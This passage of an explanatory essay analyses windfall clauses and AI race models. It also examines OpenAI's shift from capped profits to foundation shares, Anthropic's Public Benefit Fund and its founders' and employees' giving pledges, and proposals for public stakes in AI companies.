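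Competition is a harder problem, because investors may prefer a firm that has not promised away part of its future profits. The clause could then help a less generous company win. The authors suggested that a signatory could pay in shares and give new investors a superior claim to windfall profits. This would help the company raise money but put those investors ahead of the public. The authors accepted that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives, and they were "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt it.

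Proponents of the windfall clause appeal mostly to companies' self-interest. A signatory might find it easier to recruit researchers, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize it. One precedent they cite is a warning about such motives. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

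No major AI developer has publicly signed a windfall clause. As of 2019, O'Keefe had pitched the idea informally in a few places and received generally positive reactions, but had held no formal talks with companies.

### Could sharing the prize slow a race?

Profit sharing might also make a catastrophe less likely. Developers may cut corners on safety because they are afraid of losing to one another. If the winner has to give away much of the profit, losing matters less, and every developer can be more careful.

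*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explores this idea by extending an earlier mathematical model of an AI race. Each firm in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. A measure of rivalry, *e*, is 0 if a firm values a rival's victory as much as its own and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

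When the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader does best by choosing a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of rivalry, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and rivalry of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

Under a windfall clause, the winner gives away a share *p* of the prize. How much this helps depends on how the firms value the causes that receive the money. Let *d* be 0 if they value a donation as much as winning the prize themselves, and 1 if they find it as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies rivalry by (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, rivalry falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader is also better off, even though it keeps only half the prize, because it is much more likely to avoid disaster and places some value on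 the donations.

Bova and colleagues found that firms would often gain by signing. In their main example, two firms would benefit from pledging the entire prize if *d* was at most about 0.4, and the pledge would remove the danger completely. Signing became more attractive with more competitors or stronger rivalry, because an unrestrained race was then more dangerous for the firms. Firms that later learned who was ahead would usually still prefer the clause to none, although the leader would want to weaken it.

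These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race has a single winner, that a disaster hurts every firm equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. In the model, the clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so the results don't support a company's claim that its own pledge has made the race safer.

The size of the pledge also matters. Under the illustrative brackets, a firm whose profit equals 2% of world output gives away only about a tenth of that profit. If the winner gives away a tenth of the prize instead of half, the leader's safety level in the example above rises only from 0.4 to about 0.44. To make the leader completely safe, the winner would have to give away about 65% of the prize.

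### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker view of racing but also recommends sharing the prize. Tan's model has two rivals, each deciding when to deploy a very powerful AI. The longer they wait, the more likely the AI is to be safe. Let *V* be the value of a safe AI, *q* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of the investment, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each rival, and *S* the loser's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are then:

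- **For the rival that deploys first:** (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- **For the other rival:** *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same for both rivals, because a disaster would ruin them both whoever caused it. It therefore cancels out when each rival compares deploying first with coming second, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not delay deployment. Tan calls the situations in which rivals deploy even though the first to do so expects to lose by it the "suicide region". This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

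Suppose that *I* is 1, *q* is 0.8, *D* is 10 and the loser gets nothing. The rivals will deploy once *V* reaches 1.25, but the one that goes first would expect to profit only after *V* reached 3.75, and the two together would benefit only after it reached 6.25. Tan calculates that they would wait until *V* reached 6.25 if the loser's share were (1 − *q*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*), which is 0.4 in this example. As the losses from a catastrophe grow, the required share approaches one half. Tan's measure of social benefit includes only the two rivals. If it also included everyone else's losses, the rivals should wait much longer.

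Tan presents a windfall clause as a way to share the prize, but in these equations the shared money goes to the losing rival, whereas O'Keefe's clause would give it to the public. If the rival gets nothing from the public's share, then by the same reasoning, giving the public 40% would delay deployment only until *V* reached about 2.1. The winner would have to give away 80% to delay it until *V* reached 6.25. In the model Bova and colleagues used, public donations work better because the losing firms may care about the causes that receive them.

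The models' findings about danger are compatible because they concern different decisions. Bova and colleagues asked whether firms would agree to share the prize, and found that greater danger made them keener to sign. Tan took the shared portion as given, asked when rivals already in a race would deploy, and found that danger had no effect on deployment. Greater danger could therefore make an agreement more attractive and still fail to restrain rivals who had not reached one. Both models are theoretical, and neither shows how real companies would behave. Tan's result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If coming second were still lucrative, the pressure to rush would already be weaker.

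### Lowering the risk and paying for it

If a windfall clause did slow a race, and this cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, the companies would owe people less, because they would be exposing them to less risk. They would still owe something for the remaining 7%. A driver who slows down near a school puts the children in less danger, but slowing down does not compensate them for the danger that remains. And if the companies had no right to impose the other three percentage points of risk, they could not treat removing them as a gift.

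Any later payment could count toward the remaining debt, but only survivors would receive it, since in both models a disaster leaves no prize to share. Lower risk helps everyone in danger, including people who would otherwise have died. Someone who mainly fears extinction therefore has more reason to care whether the clause makes companies more careful than whether it would ever pay her.

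## OpenAI: from profit caps to foundation shares

In 2019 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, capped what its investors could earn and promised the excess to a nonprofit, a promise with a similar aim to the windfall clause. In October 2025 it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. The nonprofit gained a stake worth more than $100 billion that it could start to use immediately, but gave up a potentially much larger claim on extreme profits.

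### How the caps worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and wanted to raise money from investors. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which worked as follows:

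1. Investors put money into OpenAI LP, and employees received stakes in it. The nonprofit's board controlled the company.
2. Each investor agreed in advance on a cap, the most that the investment could ever return. In the first round the cap was 100 times the sum invested.
3. Investors and employees could receive returns until they reached their caps.
4. Any return above a cap belonged to the nonprofit.

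OpenAI called the cap of 100 times "commensurate with the risks in front of us", evidently meaning the risk that investors would lose their money. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned of machines pursuing the wrong goals and of malicious people subverting AI systems. But it did not mention those dangers in explaining the cap, and the nonprofit's share did not depend on them.

TechCrunch illustrated the first cap with a $10 million investment, whose returns would be capped at $1 billion. Suppose this investment earns 0.5% of everything OpenAI pays its owners, and OpenAI pays them $50 billion a year. The investor receives $250 million a year and reaches the cap after four years. From the fifth year on, the $250 million a year that an ordinary shareholder would have kept goes to the nonprofit for as long as the profits last.

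In 2019 OpenAI expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. If the company earned 100 times what it owed them, the nonprofit would get 99% of the total. Once every investor and employee had reached a cap, the nonprofit would receive every further dollar. In this respect the promise was more generous than the windfall clause, whose illustrative rates never exceed 50%.

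However, no single cap covered the whole company. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* suggested that OpenAI was better described as a company that tends to negotiate caps with its investors. The post also cited 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged.

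A rise of 20% a year would have weakened the promise considerably. If the rise compounds, a cap of 100 times the investment becomes about 620 times after ten years. In the example above, the investor would have received $1 billion after four years, but by then the cap would have reached about $2.1 billion and would be rising each year by more than the investor was receiving. Unless OpenAI's payments also grew, the investor would never reach the cap and the nonprofit would never receive anything from that stake.

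### The exchange of October 2025

In 2019 OpenAI had reserved the right to change the arrangement "as the world changes". Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in a May 2025 letter that the caps had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but that they no longer did. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quoted the letter and also pointed to pressure from investors in the company's two latest funding rounds, who could reportedly demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not free itself from nonprofit control by certain deadlines.

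OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but changed what each owner could claim. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. All owners now hold the same kind of stock, and there is no cap on investors' returns. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

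The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to buy shares later at a set price. The Foundation gets more shares from it only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. Starting from the October 2025 valuation, such a rise would make the company worth more than $5 trillion, or more still if OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime. The further the price exceeds the threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI called the possible addition "significant" but gave no number.

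The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them, so in principle it could slow the company down if the danger became too great. But at first, all the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, were also to sit on the company's board, and a second director was to leave that board within a year. OpenAI completed the conversion after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Elon Musk, one of its founders, challenged the conversion in court.

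### What each structure would pay

The two structures are hard to compare exactly because OpenAI's agreements with individual investors are private. In a simple model, let *V* be the value of the whole company and *C* the total that all investors and employees could receive under their caps. Under the caps, the nonprofit would get nothing until *V* exceeded *C*, and *V* − *C* after that. Under the new structure, the Foundation gets 0.26*V*.

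The figures below rest on these assumptions:

- The caps add up to $1 trillion and stay fixed. This total is only an illustration.
- Investors and employees receive everything up to their caps before the nonprofit receives anything. If the nonprofit would in fact have shared in earlier profits, the figures for the caps are too low.
- The Foundation keeps its full 26%, although new share issues could reduce it.
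- The warrant is worth nothing.
- The company reaches the same value under either structure, and its owners can eventually turn all of that value into cash. Taxes and inflation do not matter.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's 26% stake | Better for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion | Shares, by $130 billion |
| $852 billion | $0 | $222 billion | Shares, by $222 billion |
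| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion | Caps, by $480 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | Caps, by $2.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | Caps, by $6.4 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $13 trillion | Caps, by $36 trillion |

The second row uses OpenAI's mid-2026 valuation from PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). At that value, the Foundation is far better off with shares. The two structures pay it the same amount at a valuation of about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the caps pay more, by a growing margin, because the nonprofit would have received all of each extra dollar and now receives 26 cents. The other 74 cents go to Microsoft, employees and other investors. A different total for the caps would change the break-even point but not the split of each dollar beyond the caps. The break-even point would be about $680 billion if the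 caps totaled $500 billion, and about $4 trillion if they totaled $3 trillion.

Unless the warrant is very large, it closes only part of the gap. Suppose it lets the Foundation buy a tenth of the company at a $5 trillion valuation. If the company were worth $10 trillion in 2040, the warrant would add $500 billion, ignoring dilution, and bring the Foundation's total to $3.1 trillion. The Foundation would have to own 90% of the company to match the $9 trillion it would have received under the caps.

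The reported yearly increase matters more. If the $1 trillion total had grown by 20% a year, it would have reached about $15.4 trillion after 15 years. A company worth $10 trillion would then have owed the nonprofit nothing, and the 26% stake would be clearly better. At $50 trillion, the nonprofit would still have received more under the caps, about $35 trillion against $13 trillion. Whether the Foundation lost by the exchange therefore depends partly on whether it gave up the caps OpenAI announced in 2019 or those newspapers reported in 2023.

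### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the claims on OpenAI's future profits and had settled for about a quarter of the company. He also thought that valuing the whole company at $500 billion was too low, because investors who buy a capped stake pay only for profits up to their cap, and the nonprofit's claim on everything above the caps has to be added to what they paid. In another post, he argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he said the nonprofit was selling the promise of AGI going well, which could make the company trillions of dollars, and shouldn't "sell it cheap."

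Mowshowitz's argument depends on how likely extreme success is. Suppose OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion, with the caps fixed at $1 trillion as before. If the chance of the higher value is 10%, the old claim has an expected value of $900 billion, and a 26% stake has an expected value of $377 billion. The two are equal when the chance is about 2%. Above about 6%, the nonprofit's claim was worth more than half of the company's expected value, as he maintained. If the caps had instead grown for ten years at the reported rate, the chance would have to be about 10% for the old claim to be worth as much as the shares.

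Altman's reason for dropping the caps can support a lower figure. If several companies build AGI, price competition may keep any of them from earning the profits that would have gone to the nonprofit. But if extreme profits were that unlikely, a promise to hand them over would have cost investors little, and OpenAI could have kept some version of it. OpenAI made its promise early, as proponents of the windfall clause advise, and still withdrew it once investors had more at stake.

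Transformer reported that OpenAI answered the complaint about price by saying that the Foundation has the warrant as well as its 26%. Mowshowitz objected that outsiders could not tell what "significant" additional equity meant. The company's broader case is about timing. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, welcomed a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited many years for its first dollar. A shareholder can sell some stock or borrow against it, and its stake gains value as the share price rises. OpenAI also argued that a simpler structure would help it raise money and keep talented staff, which could make the company more valuable to all its owners.

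In the extreme case, that last argument works only if the effect is very large. In the model above, a company worth $5 trillion under the caps would have given the nonprofit $4 trillion. For a 26% stake to be worth as much, the company would have to reach about $15.4 trillion. The argument is much stronger in more ordinary outcomes, because a company that could not raise money might never have reached its caps.

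The argument about timing is strong for someone exposed to AI risk. Money that arrives only after AGI has made its owners rich cannot help people who die before then, or pay for precautions when they are most needed. A smaller sum now could be worth more to that person than a much larger one in 2040. But she would still have lost her best prospect of sharing in the gains if the gamble on AGI paid off, and she had no say in the change from profit caps to foundation shares. Neither structure gave her a claim of her own, since the money goes to a charity that decides how to spend it. OpenAI has separately proposed a public wealth fund that would pay people more directly.

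### What the Foundation has paid out

If the main advantage of the shares is that they provide money earlier, the nonprofit's spending to date is a fair test of this. In its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, the nonprofit reported total assets of only $14.7 million at the end of 2024, before the exchange. It evidently assigned little or no value there to its claim to profits above the caps. It spent $7.8 million that year and about $30 million in total from 2019, when it created the capped-profit company, through 2024.

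A year later the Foundation's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* put the shares at $140.2 billion and rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, nearly all of it in one $40.5 million round for 208 American nonprofits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described that round as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then.

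The grants came to about 25 cents for every $1,000 of holdings. This comparison is harsh because the Foundation received its shares only two months before the end of 2025. Much of its wealth also exists only on paper, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out, so the Foundation has to sell shares or borrow to spend it. That could become easier if OpenAI goes public. The company filed confidentially to do so in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, but had not decided on a date.

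American law does not require the Foundation to give money away faster. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on holdings of $167 billion. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which is exempt from that rule.

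The Foundation has promised much more than it has paid. In October 2025 Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience" but gave no deadline. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, published in March 2026, set a nearer goal of at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum also covers jobs and community programs, so only part of it counts toward the $25 billion. Even if all of it did, the Foundation would need 25 years to meet the commitment at $1 billion a year.

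In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation reported that it was "well on our way" to the $1 billion, without saying how much it had paid. It had announced several large grants and programs by the autumn:

- **May:** $250 million for work on the economic effects of AI, including ways to spread the gains.
- **June:** $9.5 million to complete the first People-First AI Fund, the source of the 2025 grants to American nonprofits.
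- **September:** more than $125 million for open scientific data, as Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explained.
- **October:** $50 million for 163 more American nonprofits, which the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names.

Together these come to about $435 million. The sum excludes the Foundation's grants for Alzheimer's research and AI resilience, and it counts announced money, some of which recipients may not yet have received. The Foundation is spending far more than in 2025, but its $1 billion target is only 0.6% of what it held at the start of the year.

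### Which grants reduce AI risk

Most of the programs the Foundation has described share the benefits of AI or help people adapt to it. Only part of one program, AI Resilience, addresses catastrophic risk.

| Program | What it funds | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences and Curing Diseases | Alzheimer's research, open health data, work on neglected deadly diseases | Distributes benefits |
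| Jobs and Economic Impact | Research and practical responses to changes in work | Distributes benefits and eases economic harm |
| Civil society and community programs | Local services, arts and journalism, and help for nonprofits in using AI | Distributes benefits |
| AI Resilience: children and youth | Research and safeguards for young users | Reduces everyday risks |
| AI Resilience: biosecurity | Detection and prevention of natural and AI-enabled outbreaks | Reduces catastrophic risk |
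| AI Resilience: model safety | Independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research | Reduces catastrophic risk |

The health grants could do a lot of good. One project will try to acquire and publish the records of failed drug programs so that other researchers can learn from them. Another, at the University of North Carolina, will collect data for personalized cancer vaccines. Researchers anywhere can use the results, whereas the People-First grants go only to organizations in the United States. But nothing in these programs ties the money to the danger OpenAI creates, and a cancer vaccine would be just as good a cause if AI were perfectly safe.

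The safety grants do address that danger. Biosecurity work could protect people who will never use an OpenAI product, including from outbreaks that have nothing to do with AI. Independent testing might catch a dangerous model before its release. This spending lowers the risk people face from now on, which is probably what most of them would want first. But, like a windfall clause that slowed a race, it does not repay them for the risk that remains.

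It is unclear how much of the Foundation's money will go to this work. When Taylor announced the $25 billion, he did not divide it between health and AI resilience, so the Foundation could keep its promise while spending nearly all of the money on medical research.

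## Company share funds and plans for public ownership

A separate charity owns the OpenAI shares meant to benefit the public. Anthropic has also set shares aside, but in a company that it owns. Anthropic's founders and many of its employees have promised to give away shares of their own. Other proposals would make a national fund or the US government a part-owner of AI companies. For each scheme, it matters what the public would get, who would give it, who would receive it, when, and who could change the terms.

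### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on October 18, 2026, a month before its initial public offering (IPO). It promised 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, in the registration statement for the IPO, it reported that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares, or 5% of its fully diluted total on June 30, which includes shares it may have to issue later, for example to employees. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the two documents, found no mention of a stockholder vote in the registration statement and could not confirm that one took place. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) values the shares at about $74 billion, based on the November 23 closing price of $87.64.

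For now, Anthropic has in effect given the shares to itself. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and the shares are not counted as outstanding in Anthropic's accounts while the fund holds them. Anthropic may sincerely intend to donate them, but the public will benefit only when the fund gives away shares, or sells them and gives away the proceeds.

Anthropic preferred this form to a tax-exempt charity because it makes it easier to switch between, for example, large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. That flexibility also makes the money harder to rely on, because a parent company can usually change its subsidiary's purpose, while a charity has to use its assets for charitable purposes.

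According to Token Runner's quotations from the registration statement, Anthropic's board will decide how to allocate and distribute the fund's assets until it approves a governance structure, and the fund may transfer, donate or sell its shares. Anthropic said in October that it would publish details of the structure in the coming months. As of November 23, it had not announced a timetable for payments.

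*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders control that vote through a special share that carries 50.1% of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which gives some reason to expect that they will not choose directors who would hold on to the fund's shares to please investors.

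Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. The people who might receive the money, or who bear the risk, do not choose any of the trustees or directors.

The fund could not use its shares to give them a say in the company either, even if it became independent. It holds Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but almost no voting rights. These shares generally gain votes only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

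### How the fund could grow

Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the IPO price of $83. The first milestone is $124.50. So that a brief jump doesn't count, the closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the ten days before the board issues the shares must also be above the milestone.

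Each addition also increases the total number of shares, so the fund's stake rises by slightly less than two percentage points. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and its fund holds 50. An addition of 2% creates 20 new shares, so the fund holds 70 out of 1,020, or about 6.9%. If the board always adds the maximum and the company issues no other shares, the fund's stake after *n* additions is 1 − 0.95 / 1.02ⁿ.

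| Rises of 50% | Share price needed | Simple sum of percentages | Maximum stake after counting the new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $83 | 5% | 5% |
| Two | $186.75 | 9% | 8.7% |
| Four | $420.19 | 13% | 12.2% |

The true figures are probably a little lower because the company has issued more shares since June. At the IPO price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion, or roughly 4.7% of the company's valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Starting from 4.7%, the maximum would be about 8.4% after two rises and 11.9% after four.

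The fund could still become very large. On the same assumptions, after four rises the company would be worth about $8.2 trillion and the fund about $980 billion. The fund would have received about 14% of the value added since the IPO. OpenAI's Foundation would receive 26% of such an increase if it kept its present stake, and OpenAI's nonprofit would have received everything above the company's original caps.

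But the board does not have to add anything. It "may, in its discretion" issue the extra shares, up to 2% at each milestone. To value this part of the pledge, an investor would have to guess both the future share price and how many shares future directors would choose to issue.

In the announcement, Anthropic tied the additions to the company's value, but the detailed rule in the registration statement depends on the share price. A company can become more valuable by selling new shares to raise cash, without any rise in the share price. That kind of growth would not trigger additions under the detailed rule. An advantage of using the share price is that anyone can look it up to see whether the company has reached a milestone.

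### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity in the company, according to the registration statement. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) described the pledge more broadly, as 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the IPO price, 80% of those shares would be worth about $112 billion, much more than the fund's value.

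In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei explained the pledge as a response to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The founders can choose when to give and to whom. The registration statement calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder who withdrew would break a public promise but not a contract. The founders may have to wait up to a year after the IPO to sell most of their shares.

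Giving away this money would not reduce the founders' control over the company. They hold their special voting share through a separate company, and a founder can remain a member of that company by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the IPO. As Sataua pointed out, founders could give away 98% of their holdings and still help decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote. Their pledges could make them much less rich without giving the people at risk any more say over how Anthropic develops AI.

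About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Matching these gifts cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion at a price of $95 a share.

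Much of this money may take years to reach working charities. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some put their gifts into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants over time. The law sets no minimum yearly payout from these accounts. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he thought the sense of peril and promise around AI might make this generation of donors act faster.

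### How Anthropic reaches 20%

Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee program together dedicate "roughly 20%" of its shares to the public good. It has not published a breakdown, but the other figures allow an estimate:

- **The fund:** 847 million shares, or 5% of the June total.
- **The founders:** 80% of 1.69 billion shares, which is about 1.35 billion, or 8%.
- **Employees and the company match:** TechCrunch's estimate of $76 billion at $95 a share implies about 800 million shares, or 4.7%.

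These add up to just under 18%. Employees may have pledged more than TechCrunch estimated, or Anthropic may count shares already donated, so the difference does not show the company's figure is wrong. Nearly half of the shares in this estimate come from promises that seven people can withdraw, and only the 5% in the fund was new in October.

The parts also differ in who funds them. The founders and employees would give away their own property, while the fund and the company match reduce the claims of all Anthropic's shareholders. If the company itself owes people something for putting them at risk, only the fund and the match could count as its payment. A founder may also owe a personal debt for choosing to build the technology and profiting from it, and a personal gift could go toward that.

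Anthropic has already committed $400 million in cash, about half a percent of the value of the Public Benefit Fund's shares in November. This includes $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship program that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. A spokesperson said the Bay Area gift did not come from the fund.

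### OpenAI's proposals for public ownership

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest on the public's behalf and let people share in the growth that AI brings. People would not have to persuade a foundation to give them a grant, because the fund would hold its assets for them. But the proposal was a policy recommendation and did not itself transfer any shares or money.

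In July, OpenAI reportedly made a more specific offer of a 5% stake to a US fund. The stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's mid-year valuation of $852 billion. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reported in October that the companies still had not settled how their proposals would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

Some of OpenAI's gift would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which already exists to benefit the public. If OpenAI created new shares to give the fund 5%, every existing owner's percentage would fall by a twentieth. The Foundation's stake would drop from 26% to 24.7%, so the Foundation would in effect supply more than a quarter of the gift, and private investors and employees would supply the rest. OpenAI could avoid this by taking the shares only from private owners, but they would have to agree to give up more.

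President Trump has also spoken about public stakes in AI companies, but the government would need an agreement with a company, or a new law, to acquire one. It made one such agreement in August 2025, when the Trump administration arranged to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying with federal money already awarded to the company. The deal made the public a part-owner without giving it much control, because the government took no seat on Intel's board.

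The Intel deal also shows why it matters whether the government pays for its shares. If it buys them at a fair price, taxpayers have swapped one asset for another, and the company has repaid them nothing. Shares could count as repayment only to the extent that they are worth more than what the government gives for them, including any favorable treatment.

### Senator Sanders's tax on stock

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer that would not depend on the companies' consent. His bill, which Congress has not passed, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock.

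The stake the public would get from such a tax depends on how the government collects it. If current owners hand over half of their shares, the public gets 50% of the company. If the company instead creates new shares equal to half of the existing number, the public gets one-third, because it holds 50 of every 150 shares. The company would have to double its total number of shares to give the public half this way.

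At Anthropic's IPO valuation, a 50% stake would be worth about $750 billion, roughly ten times the company's fund, but it would not necessarily give the public control. Under Anthropic's present rules, the ordinary voting shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so half of them would carry just under 25%. The trust would still elect most of the directors. A law meant to give the public power over decisions about risk would have to change these rules as well as take shares.

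### Gifts, bargains and taxes

| Scheme | What it offers | Who gives | Who receives | When | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of shares, possibly more later | Anthropic | Its own subsidiary, then people or groups the board chooses | No timetable | Anthropic's board |
| Founders' pledges | 80% of their equity | Seven founders | Causes they choose | No timetable | Each founder |
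| Employee program | Pledged shares and a company match | Employees and Anthropic | Charities, often through donor-advised funds | Mostly from spring 2027 | Anthropic sets the match |
| OpenAI's reported offer | A 5% stake | OpenAI | A US fund | Not settled | OpenAI and the government, by agreement |
| Sanders's bill | A one-time 50% tax on stock | AI companies or their owners | The public, through the government | Only if Congress passes it | Congress |

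Anthropic's fund and the founders' pledges are voluntary gifts, and the givers alone decide how much is enough. They can still count as repayment, since people often pay their debts without being forced. But debtors do not normally set the size of their own debts, so someone would have to show independently that 5%, or 80% of a founder's stake, matches what is owed.

A negotiated transfer comes closer to what Nozick called market compensation, the price people would have agreed on if they had been able to bargain. A government can reject a low offer and ask for more, which eight billion separate people cannot do. OpenAI's 5% would be better evidence of a fair price if it came from hard bargaining than if the company had picked the number itself. However, the government might bargain for the wrong things, such as a valuable stake in return for light regulation when many people would prefer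 stricter regulation.

Under a tax, a company cannot choose how much to pay. But a flat tax on stock does not vary with the risk a company creates. A careful company and a reckless one would owe the same if investors valued them equally, and a company that gave up profits to become safer would owe less only because its shares had lost value. The tax therefore works better as a way to redistribute wealth from AI than as a charge for each company's risk.

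### The charge of buying goodwill

Anthropic has given reasons for its fund unrelated to its reputation, such as the need for bolder responses to AI's effects on workers. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in May that she expected the company's success to support disease research and help people "around the world" share in the prosperity from AI.

Anthropic also compared the fund with the large stock awards that technology companies often give their executives as the share price rises, and said it was directing that equity to the public instead. What executives at other companies receive has no bearing on what Anthropic owes to people it puts at risk. The comparison is flattering because most people would rather see the shares go to the public than to executives who are already rich.

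Critics such as Gary Marcus, who wrote that Anthropic was "playing games", suspect that the companies want political goodwill. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described the announcement as coming amid growing public hostility to AI. The timing fits this suspicion, because Anthropic announced the fund just before one of the largest share sales in history. It could benefit from the good publicity immediately and decide later when to give away any money.

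The timing also has an innocent explanation. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told the Associated Press that the announcement helped potential investors "know what they're buying". Revealing such a plan only after the sale would have misled the people who bought shares. The charge is also weaker against the founders' pledges, which Anthropic says they made when they started the company, long before it faced much public hostility.

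Other gifts are more openly political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children named after the president. Such a gift could be meant to help children, and it could also please the administration. Anthropic has promised that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, but in 2026 it gave $40 million from other money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

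Even if the critics are right about the motive, the money could still do good and repay a debt. A shopkeeper who compensates an injured customer to avoid bad publicity has still compensated the customer. The motive matters more when the payer can change the terms, because a company that gives mainly to win goodwill has less reason to continue once it no longer needs it. Anthropic's board can decide how quickly to spend the fund and whether to add to it.

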